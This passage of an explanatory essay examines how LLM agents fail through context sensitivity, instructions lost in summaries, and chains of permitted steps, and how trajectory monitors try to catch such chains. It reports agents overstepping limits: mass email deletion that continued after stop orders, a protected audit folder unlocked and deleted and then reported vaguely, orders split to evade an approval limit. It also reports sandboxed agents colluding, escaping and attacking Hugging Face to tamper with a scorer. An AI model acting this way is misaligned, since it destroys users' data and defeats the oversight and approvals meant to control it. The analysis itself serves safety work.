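A company could make its invoice agent perfectly deterministic by running its own model, fixing the order of the additions as Horace He did, and keeping every document and tool result the same. The instruction "Pay this invoice if it matches the purchase order" would then produce the same actions on every run. If another employee wrote "If this bill agrees with the purchase order, please settle it," the request would mean the same, but the model would receive different tokens and calculate different probabilities. The agent might then open a different file first and end with a different outcome. Repeating either request a thousand times would not reveal this difference, because each wording would produce its own outcome every time.

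The difference comes from context dependence rather than randomness, meaning that the agent produces different results from contexts that ought to be equivalent. Agents also vary randomly when the context stays the same, so experimenters have to run each version several times before they can attribute a difference to the context. Manipulation exploits sensitivity to context deliberately, but a long inbox or an unusual synonym can also change an agent's behaviour without anyone intending it.

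Much of this sensitivity is desirable. An agent should act differently when an email explains why an invoice is $400 higher than the purchase order. It fails when irrelevant text changes the result or when relevant instructions stop having any effect.

A script reads only the inputs that its developer named. If a supplier adds a friendly note to an invoice, the note has no effect on the payment script unless the code reads it. But scripts also depend on undeclared conditions, such as the time zone, the regional number format and environment variables, which are settings a program takes from the system it runs on. For example, a nightly job set for 2:30 a.m. may not run on the night the clocks go forward, and a program that moves to a German server may read "1.250" as one thousand two hundred and fifty. Each of these conditions acts through a particular instruction, so an engineer who finds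 that instruction can tell what the condition affects. A language model processes all of its text together, and nobody can tell from the code which words will affect the result.

### Wording

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation in which an agent finds and moves household objects. Its instructions follow fixed templates, such as "put a book in sidetable". In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded 226 of these instructions in 29 ways each and changed nothing else about the tasks. Every model they tested did worse on the reworded instructions, with success rates 21 to 52 per cent lower in relative terms. The success rate of the best model on the original wording, a small one trained specially for these tasks, fell from 95.8 to 61.8 per cent.

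Synonyms for objects, as in "put a novel in the end table", caused most of the drop in performance. The models could usually interpret the synonyms. Given a full list of labels, those with 7 billion parameters matched nearly 80 per cent of the synonyms to the right object. During a task, however, the specially trained agents often had the object in view and did not pick it up. They took it in more than 90 per cent of cases when the instruction used the original name, compared with 20 to 56 per cent when it used a synonym. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited view. Part of the failure is therefore poor handling of reasonable uncertainty, since an agent that is looking for a novel and sees a book cannot tell whether this is the right object or whether a novel is still in a closed drawer.

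The largest model in the test had only 24 billion parameters, and stronger models seem less sensitive to wording. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, which kept 95.1 per cent of their performance on average when an instruction was reworded as a bullet list, though three of the weaker models lost more. But Rabanser and colleagues found on GAIA that even leading models can lose accuracy on open-ended questions.

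Evidence is mixed on how much rewording a request affects tool calls. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites work by Rabinovich and Anaby Tavor, who found that rewording made function calls less accurate, mostly in the parameter values. For a payment, that could mean a wrong amount or payee. It also cites Zhou and colleagues, who found in a simulated benchmark that paraphrases were among the changes agents handled best.

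### Tool descriptions and standing instructions

Tool descriptions in the context also affect what an agent does, because a model chooses tools by reading about them. A conventional program calls a function by name, so editing the function's documentation doesn't change what the program does. According to *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Faghih and colleagues showed in 2025 that changes to tool descriptions can shift how often models select a tool by roughly a factor of ten.

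Standing instructions can have similarly large effects. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often six models made safe tool calls under three sets of instructions: a neutral set, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, and the other models' rates varied by 29 to 45 percentage points. The instructions differed in meaning as well as wording, so a developer would want some change. But a developer who encourages an agent to use its tools more, perhaps because it asks too many questions, may not expect this to affect safety.

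### Earlier conversation

In their main experiment, Laban and colleagues split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. For example, one maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until the boy is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers later. The team ran each model ten times on each version, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

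Performance fell by 39 per cent on average when the information arrived gradually. Rewording explains little of this, since giving the models the same pieces in a single list lowered performance by only about 5 per cent. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. A gap of about 30 points remained even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero. Laban and colleagues found that the models often answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions and then relied on those answers after the user had supplied the real details. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the middle ones.

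A real user would seldom reveal a problem so slowly, but in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to produce the effect.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., September 2026) repeated the comparison with five models at temperature zero. All five still did worse in gradual conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell least, by 0.137, followed by Grok 4.5 (0.164) and GPT-4o (0.193). DeepSeek V3.2 (0.211) and Qwen3-14B (0.224) lost more than GPT-4o, although both are newer.

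Li and colleagues then tested whether a model's own earlier replies were part of the cause. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 because large changes in both directions nearly cancelled out. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Padding the replacement text to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so the shorter context does not explain the effect.

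Changing a single earlier reply could also change the result. Li and colleagues picked 157 conversations in which a model had failed a task it solved when given the full instruction at once. In 76 of them, replacing one reply turned the failure into a success. That share would be lower in ordinary conversations, and some of the reversals may be due to chance. When the group repeated the tests for 60 of the strongest effects twice more, only 43 went the same way all three times. An agent's context contains even more of the model's own output than a chat does, because the harness keeps the model's plans and tool requests, but the group did not test long agent runs.

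Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough and that the problem is a gap between what users mean and what models infer from incomplete messages. The loss does not seem inevitable. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the lost performance on a set of maths problems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents and found at least one model that kept nearly all its performance.

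### Stored memory and summaries

Some harnesses save notes from one task and add them to the context of later ones. Suppose the invoice agent once recorded that a certain builder's invoices need no purchase order, which was true during an office renovation. The renovation ends, but the note stays, and the agent pays the builder's next invoice without checking it. Pan and colleagues list reliance on stale memory as one way an agent can fail even when each output looks plausible, and they recommend recording where each stored item came from and what authority it has. They don't measure how often such notes cause failures. A script can also use stale data, such as last month's exchange rate, but its developer chose which values to store.

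Researchers have better measurements for the summaries an agent makes during a long task. When the context approaches the model's limit, most harnesses replace the full history with a model-written summary of the work so far, and the agent continues from that. Engineers call this compaction. Anything the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent can find it elsewhere, such as in a file.

### The OpenClaw inbox

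In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent instead began trashing and archiving hundreds of messages. Screenshots in Willison (2026) show that Yue sent three messages telling it to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

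Yue says her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her original instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports this as her explanation, not as an established cause. A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could have this effect. Their agent, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had an inbox to review and the same kind of instruction to wait. They compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens and then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

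The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25, and in 28 (37 per cent) of the 75 that lost the instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The summary may also have changed the task itself. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, it turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

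Other models behave similarly. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks with rules to follow. None broke a rule with the full context, but after one compaction they did so in 30 per cent of runs. Violations rose most for rules specific to an organisation, from 0 to 50 per cent, and by only 6 points for general safety norms, which models learn in training. An agent is therefore unlikely to follow an organisation's own rule, such as "ask before renewing a subscription", once the text is gone from its context.

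### Which instructions survive

Wang and colleagues inserted 15 instructions into long contexts and checked whether summaries of those contexts still contained them. On average, 17 per cent survived. Far fewer survived in longer contexts. In one set of agent records, up to about 90 per cent of the instructions survived when the context was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept about 36 per cent with the better of two summarising prompts. Instructions near the end of the context usually survived more often than those at the beginning, but not in records full of tool calls. With the other summarising prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised gpt-oss-120b's retention from 9 to 22 per cent.

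These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. Wang and colleagues built many of their contexts by joining separate conversations, and most of the models that wrote the summaries were fairly small. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81 per cent of users' 269 instructions survived the next compaction.

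The subject of an instruction made a large difference, however. The summaries lost 6 per cent of instructions about which features to build, 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Yue's instruction to wait was about how to work. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without a prohibition.

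Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary draws on the previous one. In a benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary was missing about one rule on average and the tenth about two, although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. The loss varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the lost rules cannot explain why.

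Engineers can avoid much of this loss by keeping instructions outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy constraints from the user's messages into a separate list, which they added to each summary. More than 90 per cent of the instructions survived, and agents complied with them in 93 to 96 per cent of test questions.

### Updates, and tests that do not match the job

The invoice task may stay the same for years while the agent changes. If the provider replaces the model, the same context can lead to different actions. If the harness developer edits the standing instructions or the way the harness makes summaries, the same model receives a different context. An updated library can also break a script that nobody has touched, but the update affects the functions the script calls, whereas a new model can affect every decision the agent makes.

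Salle and colleagues measured the effect of switching a harness to a cheaper model for its summaries. On PaperBench, in which agents reproduce the results of research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear change. The test covered only three papers with two runs each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a developer who tested the change only with Claude would have had no reason to expect lower scores from the other two models.

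*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that adding a few sentences to the standing instructions of a tool-calling benchmark could raise scores as much as further training of the model, or more. Many updates improve results. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested agents on reusing neuroscience data, newer models and revised instructions both raised scores significantly, though even the best combination still made some errors. An agent with a higher average score may still fail at tasks it used to complete. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its model, prompt, tools or workflow change, because earlier results may no longer apply.

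Even without an update, test conditions can differ from real use. Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, and Fortune (2026) reports that she called moving it to her full inbox a "rookie mistake". If her explanation is right, the test could not have revealed the fault because the small inbox never triggered compaction. A script can also fail on more data than its developer tested, for example by running out of memory, but a larger inbox would not delete any of its code.

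The phrasing of a test can mislead in the same way. In an 80-run pilot with two models, *Read and Ignore* (2026) reworded the instructions of agents that were free to choose their own activities. Their main habits, such as exploring and producing documents, persisted. But one model went from probing the boundaries of its environment in about three turns per run to hardly doing so at all. An evaluator who used only one phrasing could have reported a frequent problem or none, depending on the phrasing.

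Benchmark scores can also fail to show that an agent has lost its instructions. On the tasks Salle and colleagues used, an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its own files, so its score may not drop even as the rules disappear from its context.

### When sensitivity to context helps

The same sensitivity lets an agent cope with changes that would stop a script. Suppose a supplier's system renames the field "amount_due" to "total_payable". A script that looks for the old name fails until someone edits it, but an agent can usually work out from the rest of the invoice that the new field holds the amount. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that most models handled renamed and rearranged data almost perfectly.

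*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared the two approaches in tasks where an agent had to track which steps were complete. In one version, a rule-based gate matched each request to a step and blocked those that seemed premature or already done. In another, the model just read the transcript. With phrasings that the developers had prepared, the agent succeeded in about 98 per cent of episodes with the gate and about 30 per cent with the transcript. When another model rewrote the requests in unfamiliar words, the gate sometimes marked an outstanding step as done or blocked, and the agent skipped it. The versions that relied on the model's reading of plain text did no worse than before.

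Flexibility also causes problems when the agent's interpretation is wrong. If "total_payable" leaves out a tax that "amount_due" included, someone will see the script's error message and check the new format, but the agent may pay too little on every invoice without raising an error.

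## Sequences of reasonable steps that reach an unreasonable outcome

When an agent misreads "total_payable", a reviewer can point to the step where it went wrong. Other failures are harder to locate, because an agent can have a defensible reason for each action, given the information in its context at the time, and still exceed the scope of the task or defeat its purpose. Most of the software that controls agents checks whether each step is reasonable but not whether the whole sequence is acceptable.

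### Permitted actions and authorised sequences

Access controls usually check one action at a time, so an agent can take a series of permitted actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 per order without approval, and an employee asks it to buy laptops that cost $12,000 in total. The payment system rejects a single order for the full amount, so the agent places three orders of $4,000. Each order passes the check, and the agent spends $12,000 without the approval that the limit was meant to require.

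A check that covers only the current action cannot enforce a rule about a total or a combination of actions. The company could keep a record of earlier orders and set a daily limit, but the agent might then spread its orders over three days. Each new rule applies only to the kinds of sequence someone has thought of.

Each laptop order, taken alone, is within the task of buying laptops, whereas the subscription renewal was a single payment outside the assigned task. OpenAI's guide for security teams covers both cases. Among the failures to test for, it lists approved capabilities that "combine into an unintended business effect". It also advises companies to work out an agent's maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For the purchasing agent, that is $5,000 multiplied by the number of orders it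 can place before anyone checks.

### An agent that clears disk space

Suppose the server that runs the invoice system has a 1,000 GB disk with 940 GB in use. An administrator asks an agent to bring disk usage below 80 per cent and gives it full rights on the machine.

| Step | Action | Reason at the time | Disk in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the largest folders | It has to find out what is taking up the space | 94% |
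| 2 | Deletes temporary files and old installers | Programs can recreate or download them | 90% |
| 3 | Compresses last year's application logs | Compression loses nothing | 85% |
| 4 | Finds a 90 GB folder named "export_old" and writes "unused exports" in its plan | No program has opened the folder for 14 months | 85% |
| **5: ask a person first** | Tries to delete the folder, but the system refuses because the folder is write-protected | The plan lists the folder as unused | 85% |
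| 6 | Removes the write protection | Its account has the right to do so, and such settings are often left over from copying | 85% |
| 7 | Deletes the folder | Nothing now prevents it | 76% |
| 8 | Reports that usage is 76 per cent after removing "temporary files and unused exports" | The target has been met | 76% |

The folder held the audit records that show who approved each payment. The company must keep them for seven years, and nobody opens them until an auditor asks.

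The agent should have asked the administrator before step 5, when it first tried to delete something that nobody could recreate and that the request had not mentioned. Waiting would have done little harm, because the disk still had 150 GB free. The write protection was another reason to stop, since it suggested that someone wanted to keep the folder, but the agent treated it as an obstacle. The final report would not have alarmed the administrator.

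A clean-up script with the rule "delete anything unopened for a year" would have tried to delete the same records. But a colleague could have read that rule beforehand and objected, and the write protection would have stopped the script unless its developer had included a command to remove the protection.

Similar losses appear among the 695 publicly reported incidents classified in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which counts chatbots as agents. In one, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. In another, Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear one project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. The published summary of the second incident describes only a single deletion, so the loss may have come from one badly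 formed command rather than a series of sensible decisions.

### Subgoals that turn into commitments

An agent usually has to achieve smaller goals to complete a task. After step 3, the clean-up agent still needed more than 50 GB, so its task had in effect become finding something large to delete. The administrator had specified how full the disk should be but not what had to stay on it, because a person would take most of that for granted.

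Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inherited Goal Drift* that an agent may mistake an instrumental goal, one that serves its objective, for the objective itself. A literature review, for example, is an instrumental goal of a research project. The mistake does limited damage while the work stays within the agent's own notes and files, but more when the subgoal requires a contract or a purchase, or affects someone not involved in the task.

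Several incidents that Wang and colleagues collected fit this description. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it used his card to buy a dozen for about $31. Another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what it could do with a booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, it could not restore the person's place. Trying out an unfamiliar tool is a sensible way to learn how it works, but this test affected someone else.

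The most common of the 12 types of failure in the collection was an agent going beyond what its user had asked, with 261 incidents. In 91 of these, the agent was acting largely on its own. The figures come from public reports and two incident databases, so they don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

### Early mistakes that later steps treat as facts

In step 4, the clean-up agent had evidence only that no program had opened the folder for 14 months. It wrongly concluded that the folder was unused and wrote that in its plan. The plan then became part of its context, and each later step was reasonable given that plan.

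In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how errors carry forward in a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer directly. With 99 per cent accuracy on every turn, its chance would have been 86 per cent.

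Multiplying small error rates therefore explains only part of the decline, because the error rate itself rose. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models made more new mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and another wrong answer is a plausible continuation of a series of wrong answers.

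Larger models were just as susceptible, but reasoning largely removed the effect. Qwen3 models that wrote out intermediate steps were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Removing earlier turns from the context also helped, but telling a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem. The running-sum task is artificial, but the paper also reports self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including ALFWorld and GAIA.

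Careful reasoning at later steps does not necessarily fix an earlier error. The task's scoring counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even if the total was already wrong. A model could therefore get every turn after the third right and still finish with the wrong total. Similarly, the clean-up agent's later steps competently apply a false premise. It may reason carefully at step 6, make no new mistake, and still delete the records, unless it goes back and checks what "unused" was based on.

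People who build on an agent's work can pass on its mistakes too. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent from Lovable, whose tool builds applications from written descriptions, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the users it should have blocked. Nothing in the building or publishing process caught the error, and it went out in more than 170 applications, one of which exposed 18,697 user records. A human programmer could have made the same mistake, and a test with one unauthorised user would have found it.

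### Permitted actions that combine into a forbidden effect

OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, so it needs to read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Neither is a problem alone, but together they can disclose a customer's private information. Requiring a person to approve every outgoing message covers one route, but the information could still leave by another that the agent is allowed to use, such as the text of a web search. In the clean-up example, the agent was allowed to remove the write protection and to delete a folder, but doing both defeated the protection.

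For this reason, researchers have begun to build monitors that examine an agent's whole trajectory. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, notes that earlier guard models, which screen another model's output for safety, mainly judged the last message in a conversation. For the clean-up agent, that message is a positive and mostly accurate report. AgentDoG instead examines each action and its result, and tries to identify actions that seem safe but are unreasonable. *TRACE* (2026) also argues for monitoring intermediate steps, such as an agent gaining extra permissions, because they can determine the risk even when the final text looks harmless.

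A check that looks at every step can still miss a problem with the sequence as a whole. AgentDoG's definition counts a trajectory as unsafe if the agent behaves unsafely at any point in it. This covers a dangerous deletion in the middle of a long run, but it is less clear how it applies to three laptop orders, none of which is unsafe by itself. The labelling rules in *StepGuard* (2026) come closer to judging the sequence. Under these rules, an action is unsafe if it exceeds the authorised scope or materially advances a harmful workflow, and reviewers identify the first or main unsafe step. A reviewer could mark the second laptop order, but only after reading the first one and knowing why the limit exists.

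*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) argues that plausible actions can add up to an unsafe outcome, so a monitor that assesses each action separately is not enough. It also argues that the risk accumulated so far should influence which action the model generates next. According to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), the benchmarks TraceSafe and ATBench score complete records of tool use and include risks that emerge only across several steps.

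More competent agents still need such checks. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested reusable instructions, called skills, that help agents with ordinary tasks. Across five models and three benchmarks, the same skills could also lead agents to take more unsafe actions when a user made a harmful request. Some of those actions occurred in runs where the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so an evaluator who looked only at the outcome would have missed them. The experiment bears only indirectly on a clean-up task, which is not a harmful request, but it does distinguish how well an agent carries out a procedure from whether the procedure is allowed. Checking each action before the agent carried it out reduced the violations and kept some of the benefit of the skills.

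### Small departures that become the new baseline

A Claude agent ran a vending business in an office for three weeks with the goal of making a profit. According to Wang and colleagues, customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give things away. It eventually set prices to zero and bought items such as a live fish, until the business went broke. A shopkeeper might well give one customer a discount, but each concession makes the next look like a smaller change.

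Menon and colleagues measured this kind of goal drift, meaning an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective, in a simulated investment fund. The agent had to maximise profit by choosing between stocks that were either profitable or environmentally friendly, but never both. Meanwhile, news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to reduce emissions. The drift score is

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total,

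where B_goal is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B_other is the money in stocks that serve the competing one, and B_total is the whole budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is simply the share of the money in the wrong stocks.

Under pressure alone, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, but the newer models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, drifted little or not at all. In another test, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its record still in their context. Their instructions were still to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from that goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

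In a harder version, the agent had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini made the first 42 decisions, including ten after the goal changed, and then another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. The others typically put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. As a result, the portfolio as a whole still served the old goal even though each new investment was correct.

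Some of this apparent drift may come from poor instructions. When the researchers stated explicitly that the budget included stocks already held, GPT-5-mini, which had struggled before, followed the goal consistently, though most other models improved little or not at all. Models that were more willing to put the developer's instructions above a user's did not reliably resist drift better. Qwen3-235B was among the better models on the test of that willingness but drifted in several of the other tests.

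The trading simulation had ten runs per condition, and every takeover from a pressured agent started from the same GPT-4o-mini run. In a second simulation, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room, the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results still matter for companies that pass unfinished work from a cheap model to a better one, because the better model may accept the earlier model's behavior as normal practice.

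### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system, and a service went down. Amazon and the press disagree about what to conclude from the incident.

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* describes the report and Amazon's response. In Wang and colleagues' account, Kiro was given a bug to fix and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve production changes.

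Amazon attributes the outage to user error, in the form of a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* reported that an AWS spokesperson also called the event brief. Amazon denies the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

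The two accounts are partly compatible, because a badly configured role can make a deletion possible and an agent can then choose to delete. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro made that choice. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the configuration. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources for its account of the decision.

If the press account is right, the case fits the pattern well. Deleting a faulty environment and building a new one is a common repair that is quick and harmless on a test system but causes an outage on a live service. But no public record shows the steps that led Kiro to its decision, so the case is better evidence of what excessive access allows than of how an agent's reasoning went wrong. Amazon's remedy was mandatory peer review for production access, which means a person has to review the plan before it takes effect.

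### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they communicated with one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed these actions and that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

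OpenAI gave investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research access to its staff and records. They reported their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and about 5 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol.

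The most common reason the agents gave for the attack in their written reasoning was to learn how ExploitGym scored answers, so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring. Agents had found a way to obtain the answers without solving the tasks, but after reading a paper about the test, they wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack gained them nothing. Many of them worked for days because of this mistake.

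The tasks made this worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort. One noted in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from its original challenge into helping the group.

This incident is a poor example of steps that were each reasonable, although it includes growing subgoals, a false premise and a new baseline. Breaking into another company's systems is unreasonable in itself, and some agents recognised this. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but then cited the goal of finding a solution. Another paused, and a third agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

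The evidence about the agents' motives has limits. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that the company supplied. They inferred motives from what the agents wrote, which may not fully reflect what caused the agents' behaviour.

### Whether the steps were really reasonable

A critic could say that these steps look reasonable only when each is described without the rest of the run. A careful administrator would never delete a protected folder without checking what was in it. On this view, the clean-up agent made one bad decision, at step 5, and calling the steps reasonable just excuses it.

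For the clean-up agent, this is largely right. Its reason for step 5 was defensible only if nobody asked where the word "unused" had come from. The agent could have opened a file and might have learned enough from the contents. Kiro's reported decision looks similar, since an engineer would first check whether the system was a test system or a live one. StepGuard's instruction to name the first unsafe step also relies on such a step usually existing.

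The criticism works less well for the vending business. A reviewer who knew about every earlier discount might still have approved the next one, because it cost little and pleased a customer. No single discount bankrupted the business, and any cutoff would have been somewhat arbitrary, as limits on gradual changes are. The laptop orders fall between these cases. Nothing is wrong with the first order if the agent has no plan to place the others, but the pattern is already visible by the second.

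One way to tell these cases apart is to show a reviewer the full history at each step, but not the outcome. If the reviewer objects to a particular action, the agent made an ordinary bad decision that a narrower check missed. If the reviewer accepts every action and objects only to their combined effect, the problem is the sequence. A check limited to the current action can miss both kinds of failure, but they need different remedies. Requiring the agent to ask before any irreversible deletion would have saved the audit records, while the vending business needed a limit on its total losses.

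### Accumulation in organisations and conventional systems

Failure through small steps is older than AI agents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, minor faults will sometimes interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examined why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Seals in the booster rockets had shown damage on earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually accepted the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it closely resembles what happened to the vending agent's prices.

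Conventional software can fail in the same way. Knight Capital's developers had a practical reason for at least some of the changes that together caused the company's loss.

OpenAI's handling of its own agents is another example. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team saw an agent use the message board and gain internet access in late May. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system and restarted the evaluations.

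Accumulation therefore happens without agents too, but it takes a different form in them. Knight's faults built up over nine years in code that an engineer could have inspected at any time, and NASA's engineers discussed the damaged seals after several flights. The clean-up agent's sequence of actions did not exist until the run began, and it could have been over in minutes. In an organisation, a new employee or an outside auditor may also question what everyone else accepts. A single agent reads its own earlier conclusions each time it chooses an action, and Menon and colleagues' takeovers suggest that even a different model, given the same history, will often continue what the previous one was doing.

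## Confident decisions on incomplete information

The clean-up agent deleted the audit records on a guess about what the folder held. Scripts also encounter missing information, such as an invoice that doesn't state a currency. A payment script that checks for empty fields will stop and report the missing one. A script without that check may crash at a later step, or it may apply a default such as US dollars and pay the wrong amount. In each case the behaviour follows from code that someone can read. An agent may instead infer Canadian dollars from the supplier's Canadian address and pay. Such guesses are often right, which is a large part of why companies use agents for documents that vary. When the guess is wrong, the payment looks like any other, and the log may not record that the currency was missing.

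### From a missing fact to a decision

An agent that lacks a fact needs to notice the gap, estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and choose whether to ask, stop or go ahead. It can do some of these well and fail at others. If it is making a payment and doesn't notice that the currency is missing, it has no reason to estimate its chance of error. If it does notice, it may put that chance at 1 per cent when the true figure is 20 per cent. Even with an accurate estimate, it may pay anyway because it gives too little weight to the harm a mistake would do.

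Agents can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies research agents, which search for material and write long answers. It sorts their responses to vague questions into three groups: asking the user, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing the vagueness. Stating an assumption works well in a written answer, because the reader can reject the assumption before relying on the answer. It helps little when an agent makes a payment, because the money has usually been sent by the time anyone reads the assumption.

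### When asking is worth the cost

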